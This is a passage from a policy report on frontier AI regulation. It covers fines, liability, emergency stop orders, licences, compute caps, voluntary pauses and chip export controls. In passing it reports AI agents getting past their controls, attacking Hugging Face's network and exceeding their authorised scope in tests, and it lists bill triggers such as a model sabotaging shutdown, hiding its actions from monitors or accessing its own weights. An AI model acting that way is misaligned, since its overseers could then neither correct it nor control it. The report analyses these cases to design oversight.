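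Secrecy can also protect the company. There may have been good reasons to limit METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but the limits left the most important questions about OpenAI's conduct unanswered.

The direct cost is modest for top-tier developers. If a verifier assigned 40 specialists to one developer at $500,000 each, it would charge about $20 million a year before computing costs. Companies in the top tier spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would be at most about 0.6% of their average yearly spending. Delay is a larger burden, because a month spent waiting for tests may let a rival release first. Applying the rule to every leading developer reduces that disadvantage, except against foreign companies that escape it. The shortage of qualified people may matter more than money, because safety staff who spend weeks answering auditors'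 questions have less time to work on safeguards.

### The five questions applied to outside checks

Like other rules with a revenue test, audit laws leave out developers below the threshold. The federal verifiers would cover only the top tier. CAISI and AISI can test a smaller developer's model only if the developer agrees or publishes the weights.

Compliance audits review what a developer has already done, so under a yearly audit, an outsider might not have ruled on the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex until the winter after its release. Model tests can take place before release, and a verifier with continuing access could examine internal use even earlier.

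Audits probably make companies keep better records and make someone responsible for each promise. They may also make companies promise less, though assessing whether their plans are adequate discourages this, since a vague plan should fail. The quality of an audit depends on who selects the auditors and whether anyone repeats their work, and no American law yet settles either point well.

Correction is again the weakest part. Illinois can fine a developer that skips its audit or breaks its framework, but the auditor can only recommend changes. The voluntary testers have no power to stop a release. The EU's AI Office can require corrections after alarming test results, and a federal verifier could refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. If legislators want an unfavourable assessment to stop a model before anyone uses it, they have to require a licence for release and make it conditional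 on a favourable assessment.

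## Fines, liability and orders to stop

If a developer ignores an auditor's recommendation, the government may fine it or order it to stop using a model, and people the model harms may sue. Fines and lawsuits work mainly by giving developers a financial reason to be careful before harm occurs. An order to stop can prevent harm directly, but only if an official learns of the danger in time.

### How large the fines are

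The table applies each fine to a developer with yearly revenue of $70 billion. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to that figure, but the report is unconfirmed.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0014% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 0.0014%, then 0.0043% |
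| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 a day | 0.005% after a year |
| FRONTIER Act, most other duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.5% after a year |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 5% after a year |

The state fines are tiny for such a company, which takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. New York's legislature first voted for limits of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million when it adopted California's approach. Several violations can bring several fines, but a court would have to decide whether skipping the same promised test on five models counts as one violation or five.

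The U.S. House text avoids part of this problem by treating each day as a separate violation. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, and ignoring an emergency order for a year could cost $3.65 billion. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes President Trump's warning that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". None of these fines would bankrupt the largest developers, so he may have been thinking of a forced slowdown.

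The European Commission could fine the same company up to $2.1 billion for intentionally or negligently breaking the AI Act. In practice the limit would probably be lower, because the Act bases it on revenue from the previous financial year. If the company's revenue had been $20 billion that year, the limit would be $600 million.

Fines capped at a percentage of revenue have little effect on a laboratory that sells nothing. The example company from earlier, which spends $12 billion over three years without any sales, would face a maximum EU fine of €15 million, or about 0.4% of its average yearly spending. Legislators could fix this by capping fines at a share of revenue or of AI spending, whichever is higher.

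### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when:

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer with $70 billion in annual revenue can release a model a month early by skipping a safety test. If this raises its revenue for that month by 2%, it gains about $117 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $233 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. California's maximum fine is less than half a percent of that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the violation would have to continue for 234 days before the maximum fine was large enough.

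Better detection can deter violations as well as a larger fine can. If the chance of detection rose to 90%, a fine of $130 million would be enough. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Adding a way to report them would cost very little.

Besides money, a developer may fear losing customers or staff, and some managers sincerely want to avoid harm. Very large fines can backfire by giving a company more reason to promise less and by discouraging its employees from putting their doubts in writing. High fines therefore suit clear duties, such as reporting a stolen model or obeying an order, better than disputes over unclear wording, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

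### Liability after harm

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A victim has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused her loss. Both are hard to prove with frontier models, because there is no agreed standard for adequate testing and the loss may also result from a criminal's decision to misuse the model. Following industry practice is not always a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although few owners provided them.

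Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rule should also cover some advanced AI. Developers usually know far more than a court about which precautions would help, and strict liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge without waiting for a judge to define reasonable care.

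The main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. If a model helps a university discover a drug, most of the gain goes to patients and other companies. Strict liability could therefore discourage some useful models, and it would be a heavy burden on developers that publish weights and cannot control what others do with them. It is easier to justify for dangers inside the developer's own operations, such as an agent that escapes from a test, because the developer chooses the safeguards and outsiders cannot protect themselves.

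The EU is moving partway towards strict liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive that treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over evidence. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company whose network an AI agent had attacked.

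In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place as long as they do not target AI developers. Ordinary negligence claims should therefore still be possible, as should public nuisance suits like the one California brought against OpenAI in November.

### Why no company can pay for a catastrophe

A company can't pay more than it has. Its expected yearly liability is therefore:

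yearly chance of the catastrophe × the smaller of the loss and the company's assets

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. Society's expected loss is $100 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $1 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk for $2 billion a year would save society an expected $50 billion a year but the developer only $500 million, so a developer that considered only its liability would not buy it.

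Insurance can narrow this gap. An insurer that may have to pay will inspect the developer and charge more if its safeguards are poor, and a law that requires insurance prevents the developer from relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying damages. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

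Nuclear power offers a partial model. Owners of American nuclear plants carry $500 million of private insurance for each site and share further costs after an accident at any plant, up to a total of about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides who pays. A similar pool for frontier developers would give each company a reason to watch the others' safety, but a pool of the same size would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion of capital in 2024, according to the broker Aon.

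Weil proposes punishing near misses instead. If a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The company would pay before a catastrophe that could bankrupt it and kill the people the penalty is meant to protect. The proposal fits incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but a court would have to estimate how close the incident came to catastrophe, and experts acting in good faith could give estimates that differ a hundredfold.

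### From SB 1047 to the Senate's duty of care

California's legislature tried to impose a duty of care with SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Before training a model, they would also have needed the ability to shut down every copy under their control.

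The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. For a $140 million run, the maximums would have been $14 million and $42 million. The state could have sued before any harm occurred, but only over an imminent threat to public safety.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. The first objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which has the same compute threshold. SB 53 leaves out the duty of care and the shutdown requirement.

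The duty of care returned in September 2026 in a Senate draft negotiated by majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The senators were also debating whether the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That power would make the duty much more useful than a negligence claim, because an official could question a developer's safeguards before anybody was hurt.

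Supporters of such a duty can argue that it keeps up with the technology, since a precaution nobody had heard of last year may be reasonable today. It also prevents a developer from complying by following a weak plan it wrote itself. But a company may learn what was reasonable only when it loses in court. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promotes the FRONTIER Act partly on the grounds that it gives developers "clear rules of the road". A statute could combine the two approaches, with regulations that set minimum safeguards and a duty of care that covers dangers the regulations missed.

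The senators had published no text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run safety tests. The draft would have overridden state AI laws. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. Democrats will control the new Senate, so any later version may be quite different.

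### An emergency order, step by step

The most detailed power to stop a model is in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce consults the Under Secretary and makes a preliminary determination that the development, release or internal use of a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary does not have to agree.
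2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The Secretary serves a provisional order. It takes effect at once, lasts up to 45 days and must list the conditions for lifting it. It can stop all use of the model or only certain users or purposes.
4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
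5. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with a written finding of the facts and reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
6. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can do so only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The deadlines leave little room for delay. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, five days remain before the provisional order expires. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. One missed deadline would therefore let the developer restart a model that the government considered an imminent danger. Congress should let a judge briefly extend the provisional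 order.

A developer that ignored an emergency order could owe $10 million a day for each violation. But a company with $70 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $192 million a day. If the order stopped a tenth of its sales, obeying would cost it about $19 million a day, almost twice the fine for one violation. The other penalties therefore matter more. A court must order compliance if the government shows a violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order can go to prison for up to ten years.

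### Other powers to stop a model

Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would add corrective orders for serious weaknesses that are not yet emergencies, and the SAFE AI Act outline includes its own emergency power. Without full texts, it is too early to judge how quickly either power would work or what evidence it would require.

The AI Kill Switch Act has lower triggers. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act if a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary could also act without any such harm if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, concealed its actions from monitoring systems or gained unauthorised access to its own weights.

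The response would have to be proportionate. Officials might first tell a developer to block some users, disable one ability or reduce the model's computing power, and order a full shutdown only if these steps were not enough. The developer would carry out the order itself and keep the weights and records for investigators, and it might have to move customers to an earlier model. This is sensible, since a sudden shutdown could harm a hospital that relies on the system. However, the bill covers only developers that earn at least $500 million a year from the system, and it excludes incidents during structured testing.

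Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which officials could not stop a model on their own. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays a report by Politico.

| Power | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, with court review after the final order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
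| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Serious harm or listed misbehaviour |
| Senate draft | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Before release, if it judges a model unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the Act or serious concern about systemic risk |

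Anthropic's draft would protect developers from an official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act is weak on this point, because courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. But requiring officials to persuade a judge first may delay an order by hours or days, and the judge may know little about the technology. A better rule would let the Secretary's order take effect immediately and require a judge to confirm it within a week.

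The European Commission can already restrict, withdraw or recall a model, normally after giving the developer at least ten working days to respond. A developer that refuses to comply risks the 3% fine. The Commission can close the EU market to a model, but it has no clear power to stop an American company from training that model or using it internally in California.

### Whether the evidence would arrive in time

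OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own test a week after the attack had ended. An order issued the next day would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, though it might have prevented a second attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would also have needed to show an imminent catastrophic risk, and the July attack fell far short of that threshold. The Secretary could have argued that the same agents might do far worse next time, but a developer's lawyers would have had many arguments against this.

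Clear evidence of an imminent catastrophe may appear only hours before it, or never. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI audits, says in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. The Kill Switch Act's behavioural triggers are therefore more practical than waiting for clear evidence of catastrophe. An official can establish from logs that a model disabled its monitoring, even if nobody knows what it would have done next. Such a trigger justifies a narrow, temporary restriction, but a complete shutdown should require stronger evidence.

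### When copies are already elsewhere

A stop order works best while the developer holds the only copy of the weights. A model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in:

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

An order to stop could come too late even if it were served on the day a model was stolen. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by retraining the model under a new name. But a stranger who had already downloaded published weights would probably not be bound, and a thief abroad would ignore the order.

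Stopping one developer also leaves its rivals free to continue. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, it falls by about a third during a 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final one. A rival could build a similar model more cheaply while the first developer waited. This is a good argument for applying the same restriction to every model with the same dangerous ability, and for agreements with other countries, though it hardly justifies letting a model continue attacking people's computers.

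### The pauses of 2026

All known pauses in 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. The Associated Press and Reuters reported the later ones at OpenAI.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
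| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From September until it is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced when it shelved the release |

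The training pauses followed incidents in which agents got past their controls, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made that decision before the public could use the model, which is when a stop does the most good.

These pauses show that developers can survive interrupting large training programmes. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. The companies acted on evidence that would probably not have met the FRONTIER Act's standard, so the pauses went further than the bill's emergency orders could have.

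However, each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders had no power to verify that the work had stopped or to object when it restarted. Competition could also make the next pause shorter, since Anthropic's policy does not commit it to wait while a close rival has weak safeguards. A law could require a developer that pauses over a safety incident to tell the regulator why, and to show that it has fixed the cause before it resumes.

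### The five questions applied to penalties and stops

| Question | Fines | Liability | Orders to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule cover? | Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only large developers | Anyone a court finds responsible | In the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer; in the Kill Switch Act, only those with large sales |
| When does it apply? | After a violation, even if nobody is hurt | Usually after harm | In the FRONTIER Act, during training, internal use or release |
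| What conduct does it change? | Mostly record-keeping and clear promises, if the fine is large enough | Precautions against harm the company could afford to pay for | The use or development of a particular model |
| Who checks? | Attorneys general or the European Commission | Victims, through documents a court makes the company produce | Officials who depend on reports, tests and referrals from outside assessors |
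| Who can compel correction in time? | A court, if the law allows an injunction as well as a fine | A court, but rarely before the first harm | The responsible official, if the evidence comes early and the developer controls every copy |

An order also can't stop a model faster than the developer can shut it down. If engineers have to work out which customers depend on a model while it is attacking someone's network, they may lose hours. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the means of shutting a model down, and Congress should add that duty to the FRONTIER Act. The duty should cover models in testing and internal use, and should require developers to rehearse a shutdown regularly.

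## Licences, capability limits and bans

Under a stop order, a developer may carry on until an official shows that its model is dangerous. Under licences, compute caps, bans and agreed slowdowns, the developer needs permission first or may not proceed at all.

### Who has to prove what

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under both arrangements. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. She did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, and it was still not on sale when doctors abroad found that it caused severe birth defects. For dietary supplements, however, the FDA has to show that a product is unsafe before it can ban it. It proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, after reports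 had linked it to about 150 deaths.

Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the government would have to show that a frontier model is dangerous before restricting it, as US regulators must with a dietary supplement. A licence would instead require the developer to show first that the model is safe, as a drug's maker must. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with frontier models.

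| Rule | What someone has to prove | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order | The government proves danger | The model stays in use |
| Licence | The developer proves that it meets a safety standard | The developer waits |
| Compute cap | The developer shows how much compute it used | Smaller models go ahead and larger ones do not |
| Ban | The government proves that a model fits the forbidden description | The developer may go ahead, at its own legal risk |
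| Agreed slowdown | Each participant shows that it is keeping to the agreed pace | The others may stop cooperating |

A licensing law also has to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't respond to an application. In 1960 a US drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, had to keep finding its application incomplete to keep the drug off the market. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold.

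### Licences to train and to release

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early case for regulating these models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, registration of developers, and ways to enforce compliance, which could include requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They thought licences were suitable only for the riskiest activities, where other rules seemed inadequate.

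A licence to release does not cover a developer's own tests and internal use. A licence to train is decided before there is a model to examine, so the regulator can judge only the developer's security, monitoring and past conduct. With a licence for internal use, there would be a finished model to test before the developer used it in its own research.

The closest thing in force to a licence is China's security assessment for some public services, but it deals mainly with content.

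Anthropic has moved towards licensing in stages. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model it found too risky, but would have to make the case for doing so. His proposal of 30 November goes further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that an agency could halt the training or use of highly capable models that failed the standards.

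### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive federal bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and require licences once the pause ends. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules. Companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

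People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in early November. It will lapse when the present Congress ends.

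The definition of superintelligence is the bill's weakest part. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it in two ways. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that products already on sale do this. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability no one can safely test.

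The bill would also ban "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help people design weapons of mass destruction. A model that can write convincing fiction can also deceive people, so a ban on the capacity to deceive could cover almost every chatbot. A ban on models that actually deceive their developers would be narrower, and an auditor could look for examples.

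A ban on AI self-improvement raises a similar problem. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna called for one in September. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a ban on using AI to improve AI would outlaw ordinary work. If the ban covered only models that build their successors without human involvement, a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each step. A workable law would have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, such as what to train and when to start.

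### Compute caps and draft treaties

A cap on training compute avoids arguments about what a model can do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction, has since produced a more detailed draft.

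*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council.

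Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep chips together that equalled more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would reach the cap in:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A hundred such clusters would need only 18 days if they worked together perfectly, though ordinary internet connections would slow them greatly. Inspectors could therefore ignore a single hidden cluster but would have to detect a network of them.

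A fixed cap also gets looser as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will fit under the cap in about 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, without which the cap would eventually fail. That restriction is the most troubling part of their plan, because officials would have to decide which computer science is too dangerous to do.

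Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a cruder limit, a halt to building AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. Developers could still train on the chips they already have.

### Agreeing to slow down

In 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Elon Musk, called for a pause of at least six months on the largest training runs, but the leading companies did not stop. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei has said much the same about a pause by other countries.

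"Pacing the frontier" is the phrase now in use, and also the title of an open letter. The economics blog Noahpinion defines pacing as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says it does not mean halting training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

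His plan starts with the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. The companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking American antitrust law, so this step needs government support. The third step is an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a proposal for a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of later models, though safety work would be exempt. Business Standard reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version.

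The delay this causes depends on how much the new model speeds up research:

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

Business Standard also reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast with help from AI. If AI doubles the speed of progress, Anthropic's wait delays it by at most one week, while the proposed legal wait would delay it by 30 to 45 days. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, the legal wait would cause a delay of 54 to 81 days. The real delays would be shorter, because developers could keep using their older models. But the rule would slow companies most when AI did most of the research, which is when staff would most need time to understand a new model.

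A waiting period also has the advantage that it ends on a fixed date, unless an agency extends it, so nobody has to prove anything. Its weakness is that someone must decide which models count as advancing the frontier, and a developer could train a slightly weaker model and use it immediately.

Voluntary slowdowns have so far been modest. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

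Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk expects research itself to continue, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. If he is right, the gap between what companies use and what outsiders can examine will grow.

### The argument for permission first

The case for requiring permission has three steps, each open to dispute. Some harms cannot be reversed, so learning from the first accident is not enough. Tests cannot yet show that a frontier model is safe. Therefore, the developer should not proceed until somebody else is satisfied.

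**Some harms cannot be reversed**, such as a pandemic, human extinction or the publication of a model's weights. People can repair or compensate for most harm from AI so far, including the attack on Hugging Face. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Take the model from the discussion of audits, which would bring benefits of $150 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A three-month delay would lose $37.5 billion of benefits, so it pays for itself if the extra safety work cuts the chance of the catastrophe by more than:

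37.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.375 percentage points

A delay with nothing planned for it would achieve almost none of this, so a licence law should specify what must happen during that time, such as a particular test or a fix to the developer's security.

**Tests cannot show that a model is safe.** Evaluators can miss rare behaviour, and models can recognise when they are being tested. If nobody can prove that a model is safe, a licence that requires such proof amounts to a ban. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure because they know how often pumps and cables fail, but AI developers have no comparable data.

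A regulator could instead ask whether a new model is about as safe as models already in use. That standard is easier to meet, but it can let risk build up over time. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as risky as the original. A better standard would list things that inspectors can check, such as logs that agents cannot alter, a rehearsed shutdown, and safeguards that withstand a set amount of expert attack. Meeting this standard would show that a developer was careful, but not that its model was safe.

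In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful operation can make the risks very small. If careful operation cannot do this, extra months of testing will not make superintelligence safe, and the case for a long ban becomes stronger.

**Permission must come first.** Someone who accepts the other two steps may still distrust whoever gives permission. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan does nothing to control the officials who could stop a model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford would let those companies shut out competitors.

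The second complaint is weaker for developers that can already pay for 10^26 operations, but it becomes stronger if the threshold falls. The first applies at any threshold, because a government that decides who may train models could reward its friends or keep the best models for its own police and army. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to decide well, and his June proposal limits their power to four named dangers and includes protection against favouritism. A licence law should also require written reasons and a deadline for each decision, and allow an appeal to a court.

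Concentration of power is an even larger problem for a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some paths to authoritarian abuse, cost investors money, and mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think the AI race is more dangerous. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 rather than one in ten could reasonably reject the agreement.

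### Rivals abroad

President Trump objects that a slowdown would mean losing the AI race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, and he told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. WLRN reports that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax. His administration prefers voluntary testing and is very unlikely to accept a licensing requirement.

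The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the rivals are. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A pause by the United States alone would therefore probably gain less than the one or two years he wants. It might gain more time if Chinese developers rely on American models to train their own, since they would have no new ones to copy.

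Even a six-month lead can be worth using. It would give enough time to repair a developer's test environment or warn the owners of vulnerable software, but probably not to solve a hard scientific problem about how models think. A limited licence can therefore make sense for one country acting alone, but a ban on superintelligence needs other countries to join. Sanders accepts the need for an international agreement, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he compares an agreement with China to Ronald Reagan's arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

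The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary, quotes the state-run Global Times as calling the essay an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". But after the September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. Sharing incident reports is much easier than limiting training, and could give each side some practice in checking the other's claims.

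### Enforcing a limit across borders

A country can require foreign developers to get a licence before they sell to its residents. This works for a company that runs its model on its own servers and wants paying customers, but not for one that gives its weights away, because anyone can download them and the developer loses no sales by ignoring the law.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that one country refuses to license could appear in a free, downloadable model within months, unless other countries restrict it too. A legislature could forbid companies to host unlicensed models, but this would affect hospitals and banks far more than criminals. Defences outside the model would matter more once such models were freely available.

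Chips are easier to control than files because few companies can make the most advanced ones and a frontier training run takes thousands of them. A government can therefore enforce a limit on training by deciding who may buy or rent them. American export controls could serve this purpose, but they are now meant mostly to keep China behind, and the administration has applied them unevenly.

In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If those 150,000 performed like H100s, Tencent could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

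A developer can also get around an export ban by renting chips in another country. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added seven companies to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Members of Congress want to add tighter controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions.

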